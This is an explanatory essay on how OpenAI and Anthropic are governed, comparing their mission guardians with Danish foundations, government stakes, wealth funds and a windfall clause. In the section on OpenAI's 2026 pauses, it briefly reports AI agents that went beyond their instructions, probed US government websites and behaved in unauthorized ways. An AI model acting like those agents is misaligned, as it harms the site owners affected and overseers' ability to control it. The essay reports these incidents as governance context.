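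Whether the guardians achieved the opposite of their mission depends on the comparison. Fried and Reiter compare the result with what the guardians wanted, but to judge whether guardians are worth having, one should compare it with what would have happened without them. Altman was chief executive of OpenAI in 2024, and he probably would have been under ordinary directors too. The licensee went on selling ice cream in the West Bank, as a Unilever subsidiary with no independent board probably would have. By that standard, the guardians mostly failed to change the outcome, which is less damning than making it worse.

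They may still have done some lasting damage. The Israeli licensee gained permanent rights that he would have had no reason to seek if the board had left him alone. OpenAI lost safety-minded directors and researchers, and Gioino quotes Fried as saying that "overall safety has been harmed" as a result. But we don't know how many of those researchers would have left anyway, since OpenAI was becoming more commercial whoever sat on its board.

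A kill switch would have protected investors in both cases but done little for the mission. If OpenAI's investors had been able to fire the board in 2023, they would probably have done so within hours, and Altman would have returned without the staff having to threaten to leave. The investors would have avoided several frightening days, but the board would have achieved no more than it did.

A kill switch lets shareholders remove guardians who go too far, but also guardians who merely cost them money. Unilever was the only shareholder in Ben & Jerry's, so a kill switch would have let it dismiss the board whenever it liked, including over the boycott or over the factory in 2008.

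Fried and Reiter answer that investors will hold back when the danger is real. That is plausible if everybody can see the danger. But guardians exist for cases where they see a danger that investors don't, or where investors think a competitor will release the same thing next month. In those cases, investors could fire the guardians because they sincerely believed the guardians were being unreasonable.

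Anthropic's clause may not even protect outside shareholders any more. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust, outside shareholders can no longer count on using the clause against the guardians.

The paper is more convincing about how guardians lose. OpenAI's staff could walk out, and Unilever could sign a contract with the licensee, so opponents did not need to win a vote of the guardians' board in either case. The guardians' formal powers were strongest when they only had to refuse something, such as a factory closure, and weakest when they needed other people's cooperation. Gioino notes that Sutskever and Murati, who were both close to the 2023 crisis, did not install guardians when they founded their own companies.

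### Danish companies owned by foundations

Denmark has a much longer record of foundation control. Foundations there control many successful companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, in some cases since the nineteenth century. Like the OpenAI Foundation, these foundations have no owners.

Studies of Danish foundation-owned companies are fairly encouraging. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) studied 113 of them between 2003 and 2008, and noted that earlier research had found such companies about as efficient as those with ordinary investors. That finding surprised economists who expected managers without profit-seeking owners to grow lazy. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived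 longer than other Danish companies.

The survival result probably overstates the benefit of foundation ownership. A founder usually leaves a foundation a business that is already established and profitable, so these companies had better prospects than the average company from the start.

Hansmann and Thomsen also found that companies did better when their foundation kept more distance from their managers, which they measured by several features such as whether the foundation and the company had separate boards. Their explanation is that a separate board judges the company by its results, much as an outside owner would. If that holds for AI companies, OpenAI's arrangement, with its overlapping boards, looks worse than Anthropic's. But the study measured economic performance, and skill at judging profits may not carry over to judging danger.

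A dispute at Novo Nordisk in 2025 shows how quickly a foundation can act when it has the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation held about 77% of the votes and 28% of the shares through a holding company. Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and its share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024 as it lost customers to its American competitor Eli Lilly. The Foundation wanted to replace much of the board at once, but the board wanted a slower change. In October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would step down. In November shareholders elected the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, to lead the board.

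The directors who left had disagreed with the Novo Nordisk Foundation but had no way to stop it. Other investors may have disliked how it acted, but they too wanted the company to recover. This shared interest is the main reason we can learn little about OpenAI from this case. According to Fried and Reiter, the Danish foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to fund medical research, hospitals and other good causes. Its grants depend on Novo Nordisk's profits, so its interests are close to those of other shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation also earns more when its company does well, but its mission can require it to give up profit, and a guardian that does so should expect much more resistance.

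OpenAI also needs outside capital, whereas Novo Nordisk could pay for its growth from the drugs it already sold. Danish foundations can generally be patient because their companies borrow little and don't have to keep selling shares. OpenAI does have to keep selling them, so a foundation that drove investors away could leave it unable to pay for computing power. An AI company could choose to grow only as fast as its profits allowed, as many Danish companies do, but it would probably fall behind competitors that raised outside money.

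### Anthropic's trust and the Mythos model

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has not publicly fought with the company. The trust reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic initially gave only selected organizations access, including the US government. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with added safeguards, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

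The trustees did not need the trust's formal powers, which are mainly about electing directors, to encourage a limited release. It is also unclear whether anyone at Anthropic needed persuading. The managers had their own reasons to be careful, since a wave of attacks carried out with Mythos would have hurt the company badly. The episode is good evidence of the trustees' influence only if the managers had wanted a wide release and changed their minds after hearing from them, rather than having already decided on a limited one.

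A better test came in February 2026, when Anthropic loosened one of its safety commitments. It had previously paused work on a model that could be classified as dangerous, but said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a model that was as good or better. The trust does not appear to have objected publicly. The trustees may have objected privately, or they may have agreed that a pause achieves little when a competitor doesn't pause too.

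The trust has used its power to choose people. By January 2026, four of the five original trustees had left. The new ones included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research group. In July the trustees appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis (Anthropic, 2026). These people have reputations to protect and little need for Anthropic's approval, which should make them harder to pressure. But the trustees left one of the board seats they control empty for months in 2026, when filling it would have given their directors a majority.

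The trustees also write a closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. They could use it to criticize the company in public.

### Who decided on OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its own work several times in the summer and fall of 2026. These decisions might look like a mission guardian using its power, because the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

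| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Announced August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models; its largest planned run stayed on hold | The attack, and signs that a model called Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities |
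| September | Training of its most advanced models | AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, including on government websites |
| September 28 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorized behavior |

The public record does not show that the Foundation or its committee ordered or approved any of these steps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's explanation of the August pause, mentions neither of them. In September, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company did not say who had to be confident. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, an employee, head of safety systems Saachi Jain, explained the decision. She said the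 model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

OpenAI's written procedures also suggest that managers made the decisions. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations. The board's safety committee "provides oversight of these decisions". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow down work on Astra in August.

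Staff have to make the fastest decisions. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring system should alert employees within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. Fortune (2026) reported that the safety, security and research teams must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A committee of part-time directors could not work at that speed, though it could insist on such a rule.

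Managers therefore most likely decided on the pauses, and the committee heard about them, perhaps beforehand. Its chair, Zico Kolter, almost certainly knew, because he can attend the company's board meetings. The committee may have played a larger role in private. Paul Christiano joined it on September 9, shortly before the second training pause and the delayed release, but the timing alone does not prove that the committee had a part in either.

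The clearest evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. According to Fortune (2024), the committee has had the authority to delay launches since September 2024, when Altman left it and Kolter became chair. Kolter said "requested", although the committee could have ordered a delay. Not For Private Gain's account of the testimony doesn't show whether the company agreed. If it agreed both times, the distinction made little practical difference, but if it refused and the committee let the matter drop, the committee's power is weaker than it looks.

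Managers may also have paused because they knew the committee could stop them later. An effective guardian would rarely have to give an order, so the absence of orders doesn't prove that the committee is weak. But OpenAI had other reasons to pause in those months. It had lost control of its agents, California had opened an investigation, and lawmakers were calling for a slowdown. Google and Meta, which have no guardians, would have felt much of the same pressure after a similar attack.

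OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing when the committee learned of each pause, what it asked for and what the company did in response. It could leave out technical details that might help an attacker.

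## Government stakes, wealth funds and small shareholders

The directors of OpenAI's foundation and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their own successors, so voters have no say in who they are. If a government owned shares in an AI company, voters could at least replace the politicians who controlled those shares. Government ownership appeals to both Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, though they disagree about how much the government should own and whether it should vote its shares.

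### OpenAI's offer of 5%

In early July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same percentage into a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion.

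Quartz (2026) reported that Altman first raised the idea with Trump in early 2025. OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. Trump took up the idea publicly that June, telling reporters that Americans could become partners in the AI companies and would like the technology better if they shared in its success, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

Other companies were much less keen. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part, and Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta had rejected the idea. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, called it a "head-scratcher". An investor in OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" to win the administration's favor, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

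The timing supports that suspicion. Six days before the report, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Anthropic had spent much of June with two models switched off worldwide because of US export controls. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the two companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and trouble making a profit. But Altman had been making the same proposal for more than a year before the delay, so the delay can't fully explain it.

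The government had released no details of its discussions as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). No agreement appears to have followed by early December. A deal would probably need an act of Congress.

The reported terms don't cover voting, but a 5% stake would give the government little control in any case, because the Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors. The stake would, however, exceed the 2% the government needs to sue those directors over the balancing duty.

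Part of the gift would also come from a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI created new shares for the government, every existing owner's percentage would shrink by a twentieth. The Foundation's stake, worth close to $200 billion in September, would lose nearly $10 billion. Its directors would have to explain why a charity meant to benefit all of humanity should give that much to one country.

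### Intel's shares and US Steel's vetoes

Two deals from 2025 show that a government's financial stake in a company can be separate from its control over that company. In August of that year, the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. It paid with money it had already awarded Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories.

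The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote as the board recommends, with limited exceptions. The deal therefore gave Intel's directors a large, friendly shareholder. These terms are in a contract, so a later administration could presumably renegotiate them with Intel without congressional approval.

By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, Axios reported, although other chip stocks had also risen. The government's stake was then worth more than $40 billion, or roughly $120 for each US resident. No resident has received any of it. The government would first have to sell shares, and Congress would then decide how to spend the money.

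The US government can veto some decisions at US Steel but gets no share of its profits. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the Trump administration approved the sale on condition that the government receive a "golden share" carrying these vetoes. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, send jobs abroad, cut its promised investments or close certain plants early. The president can also appoint one director. PBS calls the golden share a non-equity stake because it is not a claim on the company's value.

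In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but reversed the decision after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly threatened to use the government's golden share. The threat worked because the government needed only a veto, as Ben & Jerry's guardians did over the Vermont factory.

A golden share in an AI company might carry a veto over releasing a model that had failed a safety test, or over moving the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, to another country. It would cost the other shareholders much less than a 5% stake would. But the government may not need one. It held up both companies' models in June 2026 without owning shares in either, and a law requiring safety tests would apply to every developer. A golden share is more useful for decisions that no regulator covers, such as whether a company keeps its public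 mission.

### Oil money in Alaska and Norway

The Alaska Permanent Fund receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals. It invests the money around the world and has paid a yearly dividend to almost all state residents since 1982. Six trustees, all appointed by the governor, oversee the fund and how it votes its shares. Residents elect the governor but do not vote on the investments.

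Alaska's constitution protects the money paid into the fund, but not the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's payment, and the state supreme court ruled the next year that lawmakers must approve each dividend. The 2025 payment was $1,000, less than a third of the 2022 payment. A US dividend paid directly to residents would have millions of defenders, but it would still compete with schools and roads for the same money.

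Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil and gas income. The government may spend about 3% of the fund each year on average, roughly the fund's expected return after inflation. This spending covers more than a fifth of the national budget. Norwegians therefore receive their share as public services and lower taxes instead of a dividend, and parliament can change the rules.

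Norway's central bank manages the country's sovereign wealth fund and votes its shares. The fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any company, so it can influence companies but not control them. In November 2025 it voted its stake of about 1% in Tesla against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but the package passed with more than 75% of the votes.

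Owning shares can also change what a government is willing to do. The same month, Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions under the fund's ethical rules, which gave the government time to rewrite them. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in big technology companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Selling them would have meant losing some of the best returns on the market.

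Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies differ from oil fields in ways that matter for a wealth fund. Alaska and Norway collected cash for a resource the public already owned, and they spread it over thousands of investments. A fund of AI shares would depend on a handful of companies, and their shareholders would say the public had no prior claim to them. Sanders answers that AI comes from "the collective knowledge of humanity". That is a serious moral argument, since the companies trained their models on other people's writing, but we can't determine from it whether the public's fair share is 5% or 50%.

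### Proposals for an AI fund

Trump's officials disagree about what to do with any shares they receive. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a wealth fund. In 2025, the administration had abandoned plans for a national wealth fund because of concerns about the national debt.

Sanders introduced a much more ambitious bill in June 2026. It would take half the stock of every company with more than $200 million in annual AI sales and put it into a fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes a seven-member commission that would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Large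 companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI operations.

| Proposal | Who provides the shares | Who votes them | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's fund | Leading AI companies, 5% each | Not announced | The public, perhaps through yearly dividends |
| Bessent's preference | AI companies that agree to | Not announced | Children with Trump Accounts |
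| Lutnick's preference | AI companies that agree to | Not announced | Not announced |
| Sanders's bill | Companies with over $200 million in AI sales, 50% each | The commission | Everyone in the US |

Trump Accounts would give each child money that a later government would find hard to take back. But if the shares are spread over millions of accounts, no single owner has enough votes to influence a company. A wealth fund keeps the votes together, which makes it more powerful and more tempting for politicians to misuse.

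Sanders's plan is the only one that clearly aims at control, and it has the least chance of becoming law soon. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. Opponents told Columbia Gorge News that the plan would weaken American companies against foreign competitors and push them to move abroad. Companies can't easily move their data centers, but future founders could incorporate in another country.

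The fund would also struggle to keep control while paying out money. Sanders wants it to pay out 5% of its value every year, but Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that AI companies are unlikely to pay normal dividends for a long time. Without them, the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, its 50% stake in each company would fall to about 30% after ten years (50% × 0.95¹⁰), even if the companies issued no new stock.

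Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. The fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and people who had come to rely on the yearly payment would get less.

### How much each person would get

A 5% stake in a $1 trillion company is worth $50 billion. Divided among 340 million US residents, that comes to about $147 each. A fund meant to last might pay out 4% a year, which is $2 billion, or about $6 per person.

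| Holding | Value of the fund | Value per resident | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of a $1 trillion company | $50 billion | $147 | $6 |
| 5% of a $10 trillion company | $500 billion | $1,471 | $59 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $2,059 | $82 |
| 50% of all those companies | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $824 |

The bottom two rows use Sanders's estimate that a 50% stake in the companies would be worth $7 trillion. His figure of more than $1,000 a year is higher than the $824 in the table because he assumes a payout of 5% instead of 4%.

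If one company grew tenfold, each person would receive $59 a year. Alaska can pay much more because its fund holds over $100,000 per resident, and Norway's holds more than $300,000. A 5% stake in the AI industry could not replace the income of people who lose their jobs to AI unless the companies became many times more valuable or the fund paid only those people. Anthropic has suggested a similar approach, in which everyone would have a capital account but the people whose jobs AI affects most would get priority.

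Taxes might raise more than a government stake. The federal government already takes 21% of a company's taxable profits without owning any shares, and Congress could raise that rate. The AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston responded to OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." The best reply is that a fast-growing AI company may spend everything it earns on computing power and have little taxable profit for years, while its shares become extremely valuable. A shareholder benefits from that growth and can sell before the company has profits to tax.

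### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough. This commitment would cost companies almost nothing unless AI made them extraordinarily rich, and it would give the public no votes.

The clause measures profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. With a world economy of $120 trillion, the first $120 billion of profit is exempt, and the 20% rate starts at $1.2 trillion. A company that made $2.4 trillion in one year would owe:

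1% × ($1.2 trillion − $120 billion) + 20% × ($2.4 trillion − $1.2 trillion) = about $251 billion

That is about $30 for every person in the world. Few companies have ever made even $120 billion in a year, so signing today would probably cost a company nothing for a long time. The promise also need not favor people who live near the company's headquarters.

A windfall clause would be hard to enforce once a company had the profits it had promised to share. A company earning 2% of the world's output could afford to fight any lawsuit and might have great influence over the government whose courts would hear it. Its shareholders would want the clause removed well before then. The OpenAI nonprofit's old right to profits above the cap worked in much the same way, and OpenAI removed it when investors asked for ordinary shares. A windfall clause would need someone outside the company with the power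 to block its removal and a good reason to do so.

### Buying the shares

Individuals can buy a stake in a listed company without waiting for a government to give them one. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its November 2026 offering for retail investors, meaning individuals who buy for themselves (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). That was at most about 225 million shares, worth $18.7 billion at the offer price of $83.

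According to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, the stock debuted at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.91. At that close, investors who had received an allocation at the offer price were up 7%, while those who had bought at the debut price were down 20%.

These investors have very little say in the company. Even if every retail buyer in the offering had kept their shares and voted together, they would have had about 1% of the general vote, because the founders hold 50.1% and the offering was a small part of the company. A person with 100 shares, which cost $8,300 in the offering, has about four billionths of the vote.

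Many more people will own part of Anthropic through index funds, which buy every company on a list, and through the retirement plans that hold those funds, though they may hardly notice. The Congressional Research Service reports that eight large technology companies, including Google's parent and Meta, already make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, the main index of big American companies. Someone with $50,000 of retirement savings in a fund that tracks the index therefore has over $20,000 in those eight companies.

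Index fund investors usually don't vote, because the fund's manager votes for them, as a pension fund's trustees do for its members. Some managers let investors choose a general voting policy, such as supporting environmental proposals, but the managers still cast most of the votes. Large managers could use their combined votes to press AI companies on safety, but they manage money for people with differing opinions and mostly aim to protect returns.

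Share ownership is also very unequal. About 58% of American families owned some stock in 2022, counting retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances. But the richest 10% of households own close to 90% of household-owned stock, and the poorer half owns about 1%. If AI companies made shareholders $1 trillion richer and the gains followed that pattern, the poorer half would get about $10 billion, or roughly $60 a person. An equal division would give everyone more than $2,900.

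The strongest reason to share AI's gains through a public fund rather than the stock market is that a fund can reach people who have no investments. OpenAI's April proposal promised a stake to "every citizen", including those people, TechSpot reported.

### When the regulator owns shares

Supporters of a government stake say it would give the public a direct return that doesn't depend on a company's generosity. The owner would also be an elected government, which could ask questions in public that a private foundation can avoid. If a future Congress disliked how officials voted the shares, it could change the law, whereas anyone outside the OpenAI Foundation has to go to court to overrule its board.

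The main objection to a government stake is that the government also regulates these companies. An official who delays a dangerous model may reduce the value of the government's own shares. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) argues that even a small stake gives the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow.

The severity of this conflict depends on the size of the stake and who gets the money. Suppose a safety delay lowers the share price by 2%. If the government owned 5% of a company worth $1.25 trillion, it would lose $1.25 billion, which is tiny next to federal spending of about $7 trillion a year. But if the Sanders fund owned half of every large AI company and the whole industry had to slow down, a 2% fall would cost the fund $140 billion. At a 5% payout, each resident's yearly check would shrink by about $20, and residents would complain to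 politicians. So a stake large enough to give the public real control, or a useful income, would also give voters a reason to oppose strict safety rules.

A government could limit the damage by having an independent fund hold the shares and an agency with no interest in their price decide on safety, much as Norway's central bank manages the country's wealth fund apart from the ministries. Norway has an easier task, though, because other governments regulate most of the companies its fund invests in. Congress would also need to keep the president from directing both the fund and the agency. The Council on Foreign Relations has urged Congress to define when and how the government may take stakes, because the administration has been acquiring them without clear rules.

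The government can also put political pressure on the company. Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Intel then gave up the shares, and Tan kept his job. In China, a state-backed investor bought just 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained one of its three board seats. Such pressure would be more worrying at an AI company that answers people's questions about politics than at a chipmaker, because officials could press it to change the answers. They can already do some of this through contracts and regulation, but a board seat would let them do it with less publicity.

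If the state owned shares in only some AI companies, competitors would suspect it of favoring those companies. Altman's plan for equal stakes in all the leading developers would partly solve that, but the government might still have a reason to protect them from newer companies outside the plan. It might also feel obliged to rescue a failing company after telling all Americans that they owned it.

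None of these plans does much for the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States. A nurse in Kenya who loses work to an American AI model, or is harmed by one, would receive nothing from an American fund and have no vote for the officials who run it. Other governments can buy shares in listed companies, and Norway's fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed stock, will probably come to own some of Anthropic's shares. The United Kingdom launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in British AI start-ups. Poorer countries can seldom afford such investments, so they would depend on a promise like the windfall clause or on grants from a charity whose mission covers everyone.

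## Whether acting for the public is the same as answering to it

In a CBS interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, according to Fortune (2025). Altman had said in 2023 that OpenAI's board should over time be "democratised to include all of humanity", as Analytics India Magazine reported. Neither company has held such an election. Someone who thinks nonprofit control already gives the public control, without any votes, could argue as follows:

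1. The OpenAI Foundation's directors must legally serve humanity.
2. They have the power to do so.
3. They can tell what serves humanity.
4. Serving people's interests in this way amounts to giving them control.

OpenAI comes fairly close on duty and power, since the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission, choose the company's board and can halt a release. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen still called the Foundation's control "illusory" in October 2025 because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. His criticism overlooks the nonprofit board's firing of Altman in 2023, although Altman soon returned. Anthropic's trust falls further short on duty and power, because its trustees serve a balance of interests and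 can be sure of filling only three of seven board seats. But even a guardian with a perfect legal duty and unlimited power would answer to the public only if it knew what was good for people and if that knowledge amounted to control by them.

### What "benefits all of humanity" means

A new model might make seven billion people $100 a year better off but cost another 100 million people $5,000 a year each by doing their jobs. The gains would total $700 billion a year and the losses $500 billion. A director who compares total gains with total losses would approve the release. A director who takes the word "all" in the mission literally would refuse, because some people would end up worse off, and a third might approve only if the company compensated those people. Each could sincerely claim to be following the mission, and an attorney general would struggle to prove any of them wrong.

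Asking people what they want would not settle the matter, because they want different things. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore expects a worldwide consultation to find more concern for privacy and caution in the West, and more for economic development and control of local data in Africa and India. An essay in The New Atlantis describes an imaginary case in which Thomas Newcomen, who built an early steam engine in 1712, invites Queen Anne, Louis XIV, Peter the Great and a sample of peasants to decide how the world should use it. They would have disagreed, and none of them could have foreseen the Industrial Revolution. OpenAI's directors know far more about AI than those people knew about steam, but they are also judging effects that nobody has seen yet.

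In the directors' defense, a vague standard can still rule out some actions. Family judges decide what is in a child's best interests without a complete theory of a good childhood. Nearly everyone wants to avoid dying in an engineered pandemic, so a committee deciding whether a model makes one more likely needs expertise more than a theory of human welfare.

Guardians could also find out more about what people want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. Landemore reports that the resulting model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. In 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But Claude users are not the whole public, and AI may distort what it summarizes. Landemore cites a comparison of 25 leading models with a survey of values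 in 88 countries, in which the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent.

The claim that guardians can tell what serves humanity is therefore most believable for catastrophic risks, and much weaker for questions such as how far AI should replace human work or whether to sell it to armies. The Foundation can halt a release, which is the kind of question it is best placed to judge, but it also picks the directors who decide everything else. Elected governments have no special knowledge of the answers either, but they settle these disagreements by vote, and the losers usually accept the result because they can try again at the next election.

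### Served but not in charge

Suppose a bank manages an inheritance for a thirty-year-old who cannot give it instructions or move the money elsewhere. The bank invests well, so she benefits, but she doesn't control the money. Similarly, even if the Foundation got every decision right, humanity could benefit from OpenAI without controlling it.

Defenders can reply that elected representatives often work this way too. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who follows his constituents' instructions, from a trustee, who uses his own judgment on their behalf. Edmund Burke, the best-known defender of the trustee view, told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that their representative owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment". On this view, perhaps the Foundation can represent humanity without following its instructions.

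But Bristol's voters had chosen Burke and could remove him. By 1780 he had lost so much support there that he withdrew from the election and took a seat that a nobleman controlled. A Foundation director is more like Burke in that later seat, free to use good judgment but with no ordinary voters who could object.

Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* is the usual starting point on the subject, thought representatives could depart from people's wishes but not disregard them. She writes that those wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*). The Foundation could choose to meet this standard, for example by holding hearings before a controversial release and responding to what it heard, but its published obligations don't require that.

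The political scientist Jane Mansbridge offers guardians a better defense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge thinks people can choose a representative who already shares their goals instead of relying on the threat of dismissal, though the representative still owes them an explanation. Paul Christiano, who worried about losing control of AI long before he joined the Foundation's board, seems to share the public's goals, but the public didn't choose him. In 2023, when The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described OpenAI's six directors as "humanity's representatives", three were the company's co-founders, and the others worked in technology or technology policy.

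Elections don't give people much control either. *A New Agenda for Democratic Representation?* (2012) quotes Pitkin's later conclusion that representation "has supplanted democracy instead of serving it". A single voter has almost no influence on what Congress does about AI, but voters together can and regularly do replace a government.

So serving people does not mean giving them control. A defender could accept this and argue that good results matter more than control. That is a respectable position, but the defender would have to explain why guardians who answer to nobody would be likely to serve people better than officials who can lose their jobs.

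### Rob Reich on large foundations

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, has looked for such a reason in the case of philanthropic foundations. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he writes that customers can put a bad company out of business and voters can replace bad officials, but "there's no way to unelect Bill and Melinda Gates." Grant recipients hope for another grant, so they rarely criticize a foundation. Taxpayers also help pay for this private power, since tax breaks for donations cost the US government more than $50 billion in 2016.

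Large foundations used to alarm Americans more. When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation, he met widespread opposition, and in 1916 the lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, called the foundation "inconsistent with our democratic aspirations". Rockefeller's advisers had offered to limit the foundation's life to 100 years, and Reich thinks such a limit would be wise for foundations today.

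Most of Reich's criticism applies to the OpenAI Foundation, which also has a power that the Gates Foundation lacks. It appoints the board of a company whose chatbot passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Landemore. In *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, his Boston Review reply to critics, Reich played down the danger of a foundation's size because the Gates Foundation gave about $3 billion a year, while American governments spent more than $600 billion on schools. That comparison is less reassuring for the OpenAI Foundation, whose influence depends much less on how much it gives away.

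Reich defends foundations mainly for what he calls discovery. Because no voter or shareholder can punish them, they can fund experiments that might fail or take decades to show results. His best example is Andrew Carnegie, who helped build more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917 on condition that towns contributed, usually 10% a year. The towns later took over the full cost. Reich thinks foundations should try things out and let elected governments decide which to continue.

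This defense works well for the OpenAI Foundation's grants but much less well for its control of the company. The Foundation could pay for ten ways of protecting water systems from AI-assisted hacking, and governments could adopt the best one. But by the time voters can judge a powerful new model, millions of people may already have used or misused it.

Reich also admits he doesn't know whether foundations do the bold work that would justify their privileges. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings, one of the people he was answering, would rather have governments fund experiments and let juries or lotteries choose the recipients.

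### Central banks and courts

Democracies deliberately keep some decisions away from voters. A politician facing an election may want to cut interest rates and leave the inflation to a successor, while a central banker with a long term can resist that pressure. A judge can protect an unpopular defendant. A decision to hold back a profitable AI model may need similar protection, because the company loses revenue immediately and nobody sees any disaster it prevented.

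That is a good reason to insulate somebody from public opinion, but it doesn't show that the two companies' guardians are the right people, because democracies set up their independent institutions quite differently.

| Position | Who chooses them | Who sets their goal | Who can remove them | How they explain decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve governor | President and Senate | Congress | Congress, by impeachment; the president, within legal limits | Published votes and minutes; testimony to Congress |
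| US federal judge | President and Senate | Constitution and laws | Congress, by impeachment | Written opinions in important cases |
| OpenAI Foundation director | Sitting directors | The charity's founding documents | The Foundation's board, or a court | Company reports at least once a year |
| Anthropic trustee | Sitting trustees | An unpublished trust agreement | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a term | A commentary in the company's public benefit report |

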